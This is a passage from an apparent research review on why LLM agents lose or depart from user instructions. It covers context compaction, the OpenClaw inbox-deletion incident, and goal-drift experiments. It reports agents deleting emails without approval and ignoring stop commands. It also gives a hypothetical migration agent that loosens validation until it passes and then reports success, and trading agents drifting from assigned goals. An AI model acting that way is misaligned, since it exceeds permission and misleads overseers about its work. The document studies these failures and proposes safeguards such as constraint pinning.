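|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

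Compliance fell in every case. Mittal's abstract gives the loss as 2–21%, but the averages in the table fall by 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. DeepSeek and Llama did better with three problems than with one, so the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of arithmetic. The percentages for five problems come from only 54 replies per model, and the largest fall, o4-mini's 19.5 points, is not statistically significant. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

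With one arithmetic problem added, compliance with rules that required a particular closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for the other two models. Compliance with rules against using certain words or any commas barely fell. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a prohibition at every word, but has to produce a closing phrase after hundreds of words about something else. If so, the closing phrase is a small-scale version of a pending intention.

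The evidence for this pattern is thin. Mittal used only six instructions of each type, so three failing instructions are enough for a 50-point drop. Llama also fell by 50 points on a rule requiring the whole answer to be in JSON, a structured data format, though that rule has nothing to do with the end of the reply. In a later experiment with several rules at once, DeepSeek and Llama almost always added a postscript when asked, although a postscript also comes at the end.

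Many of the failures look more like confusion about what the rule covered than like forgetting. One prompt asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and no further words, then asked for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The program counted this as a failure, although the model had clearly not forgotten the instruction. Mittal examined 187 replies that completed the added task but broke a rule the model had followed when that task was absent. In 169 of them (90%), the model had followed the rule in part of the reply or produced the required ending too early.

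An agent could make the same kind of mistake by writing to Dana when one table passes validation, before the whole database has. It would have remembered the instruction but misjudged what it covers. A clearer cue might help even if repeating the instruction doesn't.

### How much a reminder helps

With reminders, compliance rose to 90–100% for all three models. Mittal put the rule at the top under the words "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended the prompt by telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions above.

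The new prompts differed in other ways too. They left out the original writing task, so the model no longer had to carry a rule from one task to the next, which is where many of the failures had occurred. The replies were about half as long, with an average of 317 tokens instead of 624 when there was one arithmetic problem. The revised wording could also make the rule's scope clearer, as in "Your entire response should be in English, capital letters only". Any of these changes could have raised compliance even without the closing reminder.

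Mittal's experiment with several rules isolates the reminder's effect better, because it compares prompts of the same structure with and without the closing sentence. On average, the reminder added 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Some combinations left little room for improvement, since the models often followed a single rule every time without the reminder. With only ten prompts for each combination, the effect varied widely. For DeepSeek with five rules, the reminder lowered compliance by 30 points when the prompt had one arithmetic problem and raised it by 30 when the prompt had three.

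A reminder near the end of the context still takes few tokens, and both the attention example and Mittal's results give some reason to expect it to help. It may help more in a long job, where thousands of tokens separate an instruction from the current turn, than in these short prompts. A general reminder to follow all instructions would probably help less than one that mentions Dana and validation.

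Mittal also reports that following a rule can harm the work itself, citing a fall in o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy from 93% to 27%. But the 93% is for one problem without a rule, and the 27% is for three problems with a rule. Mittal did not test three problems without a rule, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop the rule caused. With a single problem, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9% when a rule was added, which is a fairer estimate of the rule's effect. The 27% is also hard to explain by workload, because o4-mini scored 54% with five problems and a rule.

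### Several instructions at once

Mittal found that models were much less likely to follow all of their rules when they had more of them. Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Working backwards from the results shows whether individual rules suffered as well:

| Model, with three arithmetic problems | Followed a single rule | Followed all five rules | Implied rate for each of the five |
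|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.1% | 32.5% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 85.0% | 65.0% | 92% |
| Llama | 100% | 75.0% | 94% |

The last column assumes that success on one rule does not affect success on another. Compliance with each rule seems to have fallen considerably in o4-mini and slightly in Llama, but not in DeepSeek. These figures are only a rough guide, because each averages about 20 prompts and the rules varied from prompt to prompt.

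These rules all applied to the same reply, while the migration agent has to act on its instructions at different times. A test closer to the migration agent's situation would give an agent one, five or twenty instructions, each with its own cue, and measure how often it carries out each one. The test should also record wrong actions, because Meier and Zimmermann's participants often noticed the cue and then pressed the wrong key.

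### Why prohibitions may weaken in longer conversations

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. As conversations grew longer, some models broke prohibitions more often but kept producing the outputs their instructions required.

The two results may be compatible, because the required outputs differed. In Gamage's conversations, the model had to include certain items, such as an incident number, in every reply, so each correct reply left another example for it to copy. Mittal's closing phrase was due only once, so the model had no earlier example to copy. A model that obeys a prohibition also leaves no example of the required behavior, but if it violates the prohibition, it may repeat the violation. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish copying from a weakening of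 the original instruction.

Results also varied between prohibitions. Gamage's clearest decline was for a ban on bullet points, but the scored replies answered a request for a detailed report, where bullet points come naturally. A ban on the word "however" held up well, as did Mittal's bans on particular words. One model Gamage tested hardly ever broke any of the rules. Prohibitions may therefore fail mainly when the task strongly favors the forbidden behavior.

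The tests also differed in length. Mittal's models wrote one reply soon after receiving the rule, while Gamage's had many turns of conversation after receiving it. In Gamage's analysis, failures rose with the amount of text, and the number of turns had no clear effect of its own. This agrees with the attention example, in which turns matter only because they add text.

The message to Dana is more like Mittal's closing phrase than Gamage's incident number, because it is due once and the agent's earlier turns contain no examples of it. "Delete nothing until I confirm" is a prohibition that has to last for days, so Mittal's reassuring results from single replies are weak evidence that the agent will keep following it. The risk is probably greatest when the migration gives the agent a reason to delete something, for example when a disk fills up. To compare the two directly, researchers could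 put the same prohibition and the same one-off action into conversations of different lengths, and replace the model's earlier replies with text that neither follows nor breaks the rule.

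## Instructions lost when the context is summarized

A long conversation can weaken the effect of the user's instructions while they are still in the context window, and on a job as long as the migration, they may drop out of it. Before the conversation outgrows the window, most scaffolds have a model summarize it and then continue from the summary. If the summary leaves out "delete nothing until I confirm", the agent keeps working as though the user had never written it.

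### From a full window to a short summary

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how Codex compacts its context:

1. The scaffold compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold somewhat below the model's limit.
2. When the number passes the threshold, the scaffold sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed request for a summary.
3. The summary replaces the conversation in everything the model receives from then on.
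4. New messages and tool results accumulate after the summary until the total passes the threshold again. The model then summarizes the old summary together with the newer work.

Most other popular agents use the same method. Claude Code tries cheaper measures first, such as shortening bulky tool results.

Compaction usually starts when ℓ ≥ α*L*, where ℓ is the length of the conversation, *L* is the token limit and α is a chosen fraction. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, it starts at 102,400 tokens.

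Scaffolds often store the full transcript, but summarizing it again for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. So the agent keeps using its existing summary, which the model wrote before anyone knew what information would be needed in later turns.

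The prompt used to request a summary also affects what survives. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two such prompts. Anthropic's default prompt is a request for whatever will help the model continue the task, such as the current state, the next steps and what it has learned, but doesn't mention constraints. The Pi prompt, which the open-source personal agent OpenClaw uses, has seven fixed sections, including one for constraints and preferences.

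A model that summarizes Monday's work so it can continue has an obvious reason to record which tables it has copied and which comes next. It has less reason to record the ban on deletions, which doesn't help it take the next step, or the message to Dana, which won't matter for days. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest that constraints disappear because the agent can continue without them, though perhaps not correctly. Summaries also have limited space. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, models reduced about 100,000 tokens to between roughly 350 and 860.

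### A deleted instruction cannot come back to mind

When an instruction has lost influence but remains in a long context, a clear cue or a reminder to follow all earlier instructions may still make the model act on it. Neither can help after a compaction that omits the instruction. The agent may read "validation passed", but nothing in the context connects that line with Dana. The agent could search the stored transcript if the scaffold allows it, but it would first need a reason to suspect that an instruction was missing.

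*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separated the effect of deleting an instruction from the effect of context length. An agent received a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did some other work, and then received a request that the rule forbade. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped.

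A wider comparison gave a similar result. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where the summary left it out. Some of those conversations contained text planted to make the summary omit the rule, but when three judge models rechecked 81 compacted conversations, the rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%.

In human terms, the agent has lost the retrospective component of the intention. People in the red-screen experiment kept that component and still forgot to press the key, so Leung and colleagues' participants who never responded after a week may be a closer match. But a person who has forgotten an errand may recognize it when someone mentions it, while the agent can only rely on what that person says.

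### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described losing control of an OpenClaw agent connected to her email (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent then lost the instruction.

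It then began deleting emails in bulk. Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over about two minutes, but the agent kept going until she ran to its host computer. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake" to move straight from the toy inbox to the real one. Her original instruction had existed only in the chat, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Afterwards the agent wrote it into a memory file that survives compaction.

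The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single news report, and the explanation that compaction removed the instruction is Yue's own. That could explain why the deletions started, but not why her messages telling the agent to stop failed, since she sent them after the compaction. In the basic loop that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, an agent reads a new user message only when the model has finished requesting tools, so a message sent during a long run of deletions would wait. The published accounts don't establish whether that happened here. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but each of her messages contained other words.

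### The same task, repeated a hundred times

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's report. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a working delete tool and an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. At 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted the conversation using the Pi prompt. A scripted user then asked for more work without approving any deletion, using a message such as "Keep going".

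| | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was missing (37%).

Wang and colleagues produced the hundred sessions by continuing each of 20 summaries with five different phrases, so they are not a hundred independent tests. The constraint survived in about 5 of the summaries. The agent was also further through the inbox after compaction, and might have been more likely to delete by then even without compaction. Chen's test is better evidence about the cause because it changed only whether the summary contained the rule.

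Restating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the deletions by more than half but didn't eliminate them. In one session, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same turn, and eventually deleted eight emails.

The summary may have continued to mislead the agent. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary left out the constraint and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. If the ban were restated, the agent's context would still contain a false description of the task. Restating the whole request would be safer, as would making the delete tool wait for the user's approval.

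### How many constraints survive

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long conversations, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and a request for metric units. The conversations came from tool-using agents, a research agent, and ordinary chat. Each constraint appeared once, at the beginning. They then used GPT-5.4 to check whether the compacted version still contained the constraint. Its labels matched a human annotator's in all 50 cases that both checked.

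| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The overall average of 17% combines very different results. Two of the methods write no summary and kept almost nothing. One retains only the last five turns, and the other deletes words that seem uninformative. The open models' summaries kept 9% on average, and GPT-5.4-mini's kept 50%, although it was tested on longer conversations and in fewer trials.

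The chat figures may be unusually low because each conversation joined about 128 separate chats. A model summarizing so many unrelated requests may drop an instruction from the first chat because little sets it apart. Only the longer research conversations given to GPT-5.4-mini needed joining, and the open models still lost at least 80% of the constraints in theirs.

Three other factors affected how many constraints survived:

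- **Length.** In the tool-use conversations, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations grew. The summaries hardly grew at all. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 533 tokens for a 10,000-token conversation and 631 for one ten times as long.
- **Placement.** With the same model and prompt, retention was 36% for constraints at the beginning of a 100,000-token conversation, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Halving the length raised these figures to 59%, 70% and 81%. Wang and colleagues infer that a constraint survives more often when it is close to the request for a summary, which comes last.
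- **Repetition.** Stating the constraint at several points helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions, and there was hardly any after about thirty.

The user's Monday instructions are at a disadvantage on all three counts because the user gave them only once, early in a long conversation.

Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, and records of agents working on those problems. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Retaining the last five turns kept 17.5%, apparently because some agents had repeated the constraint while they worked. After compaction, a model chose the permitted option in 80–86% of two-choice questions about these constraints, compared with 93–98% when the constraint was placed after the summary. Losing the constraint therefore often made no difference to the answer,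 perhaps because the permitted option was the natural one or the earlier work had already followed the rule.

### Measuring the effect on behavior

A model may obey a constraint by chance, or fail to obey one that it can still see. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate an "effective retention", which compares how often a model picks the compliant answer under three conditions:

effective retention = (*C* − *N*) / (*U* − *N*)

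*C* is the rate after compaction, *N* is the rate with the full conversation but no constraint in it, and *U* is the rate when the constraint comes immediately after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic prompt on the tool-use conversations, *N* was 46.1%, *C* was 58.5% and *U* was 98.3%, so

(58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 = 23.8%.

After compaction, the constraint produced about a quarter of the improvement it could have. But even with the full conversation, which had the constraint at the beginning, the model picked the compliant answer only 65.1% of the time, a gain of 36% of the possible improvement. So on this test, most of the constraint's influence was lost before compaction, as expected from the effects of long contexts.

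Compaction did far more damage when the model could act freely with tools than when it chose between two answers. On six of the constraints, the model complied 73.4% of the time with the constraint in the full conversation and 31.8% after compaction. It complied 27.8% of the time with no constraint and 99.7% with the constraint placed after the summary. Compaction therefore reduced effective retention from 63% to about 5.5%.

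Scores that low may not mean that any constraints were retained. The method that deletes uninformative words kept none of the constraints in the tool-use conversations, yet its effective retention was 7.5%. The formula takes its baseline from the full conversation, but shortening a conversation can by itself change a model's answers. A compacted conversation that never contained the constraint would be a better baseline.

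### Stronger models on longer jobs

Salle and colleagues studied more capable models on tasks that lasted hours, all in the open-source scaffold OpenCode. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, did worse with frequent compaction on one of the three benchmarks, which involves reproducing research papers. It scored 0.38 on that benchmark at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

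Summaries preserved rules much less well than scores. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program using only a working copy and its documentation. Three rules in the first message prohibit copying the original, using the internet, and submitting anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt contained an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

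The researchers also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, in which users stated 269 constraints. The next summary preserved 81% of them. The summaries omitted 6 of the 96 requirements about what to build (6%), but 14 of the 39 instructions about how to work (36%) and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change or do. "Delete nothing until I confirm" is a limit, and "work through the tables one at a time" is an instruction about how to work.

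The 81% is far above Wang and colleagues' 17%, partly because the two studies counted different things. Many of the constraints in the real sessions described the program being built, so any summary of the work would tend to include them. Most of Wang and colleagues' constraints were unrelated to the surrounding task. The models and summary prompts also differed. In the real sessions, roughly a third of working instructions were lost. That rate is probably a better guide than either average for an instruction like the one about Dana, though it rests on only 39 cases.

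### Ten compactions in a row

If every compaction independently removed a third of the remaining rules, (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, would be left after ten. In ProgramBench, 1.07 of the 3 rules were left on average, or 36%. The simple model is wrong by a factor of about twenty. The average loss per compaction, calculated from Salle and colleagues' figures, shows why:

| Compaction | Rules missing | Rules left | Average loss per compaction since the previous row |
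|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 2.08 | 31% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 1.07 | 7% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 0.59 | 11% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 0.35 | 3% |

The first compaction removed a much larger share of the rules than later ones did, possibly because a rule kept in the first summary becomes a short line in a short document, and the model can easily copy that line into the next summary.

Differences between models could produce the same pattern. Suppose one of three models never drops a rule and the other two drop half of their remaining rules at each compaction. On average, a third of the rules are then lost at the first compaction and about a third are left after ten, which is very close to the real figures. The three models did differ greatly. Over all compactions, the average summary was missing 0.51 rules for Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

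The mix of runs also changes along the table. The GPT models generally compacted more often than Opus 4.6 at the lower thresholds, so they probably make up more of the later rows, which would make the later losses look larger. Researchers could settle the question by tracking each rule through a single run and calculating its chance of surviving the next summary, separately for each model. Until then, a user who can check only one summary should probably check the first.

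### A missing rule is not always a broken one

Losing a rule matters only if the agent later has an occasion to break it. Salle and colleagues found that, between each ProgramBench summary and the next, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the real sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents broke 29% of the dropped ones and 19% of the kept ones. Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could easily be due to chance.

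Compaction also can't explain rules that agents broke while they could still see them. Of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs that violated a rule, 10 did so before any compaction. Chen found a much stronger effect because every test ended with a request for the forbidden action. The migration is probably somewhere in between, since the agent may have no reason to delete a table for days, until a disk fills up.

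### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the loss

A benchmark usually sets one goal at the start and scores the finished product. The agent's files stay on disk, so if a summary omits the details of a half-written program, the agent can reread the program. Salle and colleagues had the scaffold save the full conversation to a file before each compaction, but scores did not clearly improve.

The migration agent can likewise recover most of its work by comparing row counts in the old and new databases to find the tables it has yet to copy. But neither database mentions Dana, so if the summary omits her, the agent can't recover the instruction from its work. The Friday shutdown is protected from this loss only if the agent has already passed it to a scheduler.

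In Salle and colleagues' data, ordinary scores stayed roughly level as the number of compactions rose, but scores that counted rule violations as zero fell. Runs with more compactions were also longer and offered more chances to break a rule, so this doesn't prove that compaction caused the drop. It does show that a benchmark can miss rule violations if it scores only the finished product.

### Keeping instructions out of the summary

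Summaries keep more constraints when the summary prompt asks for them, but they can still lose most of them. When Wang and colleagues added this request to the Anthropic prompt, retention in the chat conversations rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

The paper's more effective solution uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives and add any lasting constraint to a separate list. After a compaction, the scaffold appends the list to the summary. This extractor kept 90–95% of the constraints in the three kinds of conversation, and the rate of compliant answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. It does well because it reads one message at a time and doesn't have to weigh a constraint against 100,000 tokens of other material.

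Chen's "constraint pinning" works similarly. The scaffold keeps rules in a protected buffer and restores them word for word after every compaction. Across seven models, ordinary compaction raised violations from 0% to 30%, and pinning brought them back to 0% using about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99% of 84 permitted actions, so pinning didn't make them refuse too much. Such protection is more valuable when compaction is repeated, since violations in Chen's tests without it rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

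A rule in the system prompt needs no extractor if the scaffold preserves that prompt, and Chen found no increase in violations for rules placed there. However, this protects only rules that the operator knows in advance. Instructions that the user gives during the conversation go into the part of the context that the scaffold will summarize.

These methods suit the ban on deletions better than the message to Dana. Wang and colleagues told their extractor to collect only instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and to ignore requests that belong to the current task. It might well skip "message Dana when validation confirms the match" because that belongs to the migration. The extractor did worst on constraints about what the agent may do, but still kept 88% of them.

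A list that protects the user's words can also keep them after they no longer apply. If the user confirms the deletions on Wednesday and the next summary omits the confirmation, the agent still has the ban but no record that the user lifted it. It will probably ask again, which is a minor nuisance. If the list holds the instruction about Dana and the summary omits that the agent has already written to her, she may get the message twice. To avoid this, the scaffold has to protect each intention's status as well as its wording, as stores with typed records of intentions try to do.

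## Goal drift: pursuing a different aim while the instruction is still in view

An agent can have the user's exact instructions in its context and still work towards something else. Suppose validation keeps failing on a few thousand of the migrated records. On Tuesday the agent loosens the check to ignore differences in date format, which is reasonable. On Wednesday it loosens it again to ignore missing phone numbers, and by Thursday it excludes any record that fails. Validation passes, and the agent writes to Dana. It has carried out its pending intention on time, but the message is misleading because the agent's goal has shifted from making a correct copy to passing the check.

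Goal drift is a gradual shift from the assigned goal to another while the instruction is still in view. The new goal often begins as a step towards the old one. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In one of its examples, an agent assigned to verify other agents' answers gives too much weight to its own role and so rejects results that already meet the goal.

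The loosened check could have other causes. If a summary dropped the word "correct", the agent lost part of its goal. If the agent took a passing check to be the aim from the first turn, it misunderstood the goal. And if the user wrote on Wednesday that phone numbers no longer mattered, that part of the change was a deliberate revision, which the agent was right to follow. Agents can also get revisions wrong. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that agents making function calls often accepted a new value from the user but put it in the wrong place.

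### Knowing a rule and not following it

People sometimes disregard a requirement that they have understood and still remember. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) called this goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*. *Binet's Error* describes a task that Duncan designed to measure it. Participants watch a rapid series of paired letters and digits, report only the letters on one side, and switch sides when a cue appears. They often fail to follow these instructions, even though experimenters first make sure that they understand and remember them.

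In goal neglect, the person feels as though the requirement has slipped their mind. Duncan and colleagues found it in some healthy people and very commonly in patients with frontal lobe damage. It appeared when the task was new, when people got little feedback about errors, and when they had several requirements to meet at once. A migration agent often works under similar conditions, since it may get no feedback that excluding a record was a mistake.

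Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, measured how often people neglect rules they still remember. They taught 88 adults five rules for each of two picture tasks and did not let them start until they could say how to respond under every rule. They counted a rule as neglected if the person then responded correctly less than 25% of the time. This happened in 28% of cases, and in 65% of those the person still described the rule correctly afterwards.

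Earlier experiments by the same group found that people neglected a rule more often when the instructions contained more rules, even if they knew they wouldn't need the others. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* (2024) outlines one explanation, that people turn instructions into a mental "task model" of limited capacity, and complex instructions lose some of their content or get the wrong weight.

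Agents can show the same gap between stating a rule and following it. But goal neglect can be present from the start of a task, while drift develops as the work goes on. The capture error, in which a more practised or noticeable action replaces the intended one, may be a closer human parallel for this gradual change. In an example from *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, someone opens a browser to pay their bills, sees their email and starts answering it instead.

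### Ask for the goal, then watch

The demonstrations of neglect suggest a test for agents. An overseer can copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the agent what goal the user assigned, whether the user has changed it, and what the agent is working towards now. The overseer then discards the copy and watches what the agent does in the original conversation when the assigned goal conflicts with another.

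| Cause | Answer about the assigned goal | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Missing or incomplete | Improves when someone supplies the goal again |
| Misunderstanding | Wrong in the same way from the start | Fits the wrong version from the first turn |
| Deliberate revision | Correct, and cites the user's change | Fits the new goal |
| Goal neglect | Correct | Omits a requirement, perhaps from the first turn |
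| Goal drift | Usually correct | Fits the assigned goal early on and another goal later |

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) describes a similar test of seven models. Each model wrote a research proposal from a brief with five to eight hard constraints, then revised it over six turns while the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design and additional components. After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the brief in a copy of the conversation. These restatements were 97.3% accurate on average.

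Kruthof's main measure is the share of runs in which a model could restate the constraints but its final proposal broke or stretched at least one of them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this share was 7.9% for GPT-5.4 and 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%, so the absolute rates and the ranking of the weaker models are uncertain.

The highest rates also exaggerate the size of the departures, because one stretched constraint was enough to count as a failure. Opus classed 91% of the failures as stretches. On average, models failed to satisfy 2.6% to 15.2% of their constraints. Human raters were stricter than the judge models and found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure and in 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

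On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence was about a third of a point lower under pressure than in conversations of the same length where the user only wrote "Continue", so the number of turns was not the main cause. The brief stayed in the context, and the models' accurate restatements of it show that they could still use the text when asked, as they could in *TriggerBench*.

### A fund manager with two goals

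Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made the first detailed measurements of goal drift in agents in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt assigned a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each turn covered one quarter, in which the agent saw forecasts, looked up emissions, and bought or sold stocks. The high-growth stocks were also the high-emission ones, so the agent couldn't pursue both growth and low emissions.

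The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no competing pressure. If the agent put 80% of its available money into stocks that fitted its goal in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift through action was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score measured drift through inaction, which meant failing to sell enough unsuitable stocks. If these made up 5% of the final portfolio in the baseline and 30% in the test, the score was 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged them over 20 runs.

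In one setting, agents assigned a goal of either low emissions or profit received 30 quarters of emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, though none ordered them to change. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. Some of these agents may have reasonably seen responding to clients' complaints as part of a fund manager's job. When the prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", drift fell significantly for every model.

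A harder setting gave the agent a temporary goal. It had to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Nobody told it when the fund had reached the threshold, so it had to check with a tool. The switch was therefore also an event-based pending intention with a hidden cue, which an agent could miss. But missed cues can't explain every failure. In one transcript, the agent correctly noted that it was in the emissions phase, then tried to put half its money into two oil companies to address stakeholders' concerns.

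Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs with a temporary goal, even after 64 quarters of seeking profit and with more than 100,000 tokens in its context. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without emails urging it to. Drift through inaction was more common. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only suitable stocks when there was no added pressure, but it kept more of the unsuitable ones the longer it had sought profit.

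At the end, the researchers asked each agent to state the goal it was "generally following". Sonnet never named the wrong one, while GPT-4o mini usually did when it had also received the emails and articles. In one run, Haiku recounted both phases accurately but reported that it was now selecting stocks purely for financial returns. Since an agent can describe its assigned goal correctly and still name a different current one, an overseer should ask about both. In another run, the question prompted GPT-4o to notice its high-emission stocks and recommend selling them. Because asking may change what the agent does next, it is better to ask a copy of it.

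### Distance or imitation?

Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. A longer phase added both more text and more examples of the agent seeking profit. To separate the effects of the two, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for every model, except in Haiku's inaction score. They then restored the original user messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these random replies.

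The researchers conclude that agents imitate the pattern of their own earlier turns, but call the second test only suggestive because most of its correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The second test is also hard to interpret because an agent that copies random strings never buys anything, and this is scored as maximum drift even though the agent isn't pursuing another goal. The first test's weakness is that a repeated token may be easier to ignore than ordinary text.

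Another test also supports the idea that the history matters. At the end of the profit phase, the researchers cleared the conversation but kept the portfolio and the system prompt. Longer profit phases then produced no significant rise in drift, so a large, unsuitable portfolio wasn't enough to cause it. But this test included no emails or articles pushing for profit, and clearing the conversation removed both the examples and the length, so the test can't separate their effects.

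All 20 runs of a given length also continued from the same profit-phase history, so an unusual history could have affected all of them. Still, the results favour imitation over distance, two explanations that Gamage's experiment with prohibitions could not separate. They also suggest that an early departure matters more if nobody corrects it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents in failed long runs rarely caught and corrected their first mistake, so it stayed in the history, where they could copy it in later turns.

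### Drift inherited from another agent

If agents imitate their history, they may do so regardless of who wrote it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using the same trading simulation with eight model variants and ten runs per condition. Under 30 quarters of direct pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, while the other variants showed no drift or almost none.

The researchers then gave each newer model a 30-quarter history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from profit towards low emissions, and had the model continue it for ten quarters. In a separate test, they changed the system prompt to assign low emissions instead of profit, and each model then continued its own history of seeking profit for 15 quarters.

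| Model | Direct pressure | GPT-4o mini's drifted history | Own history, goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept its goal | Kept its goal | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept its goal | Kept its goal | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Kept its goal | Usually knew the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kept its goal | Adopted the drift | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Kept its goal | Usually knew the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
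| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kept its goal | Inconsistent | Did not switch |
| Qwen3-235B | Kept its goal | Adopted the drift | Did not switch |

The last column shows models continuing to pursue an old goal. This is the opposite of drift, but both may happen because models follow the pattern in their history instead of their current instructions. The "thinking" variants, which reason before they answer, generally did better. In one run, the thinking version of Sonnet 4.5 noticed that its holdings contradicted its instructions and decided to sell them all.

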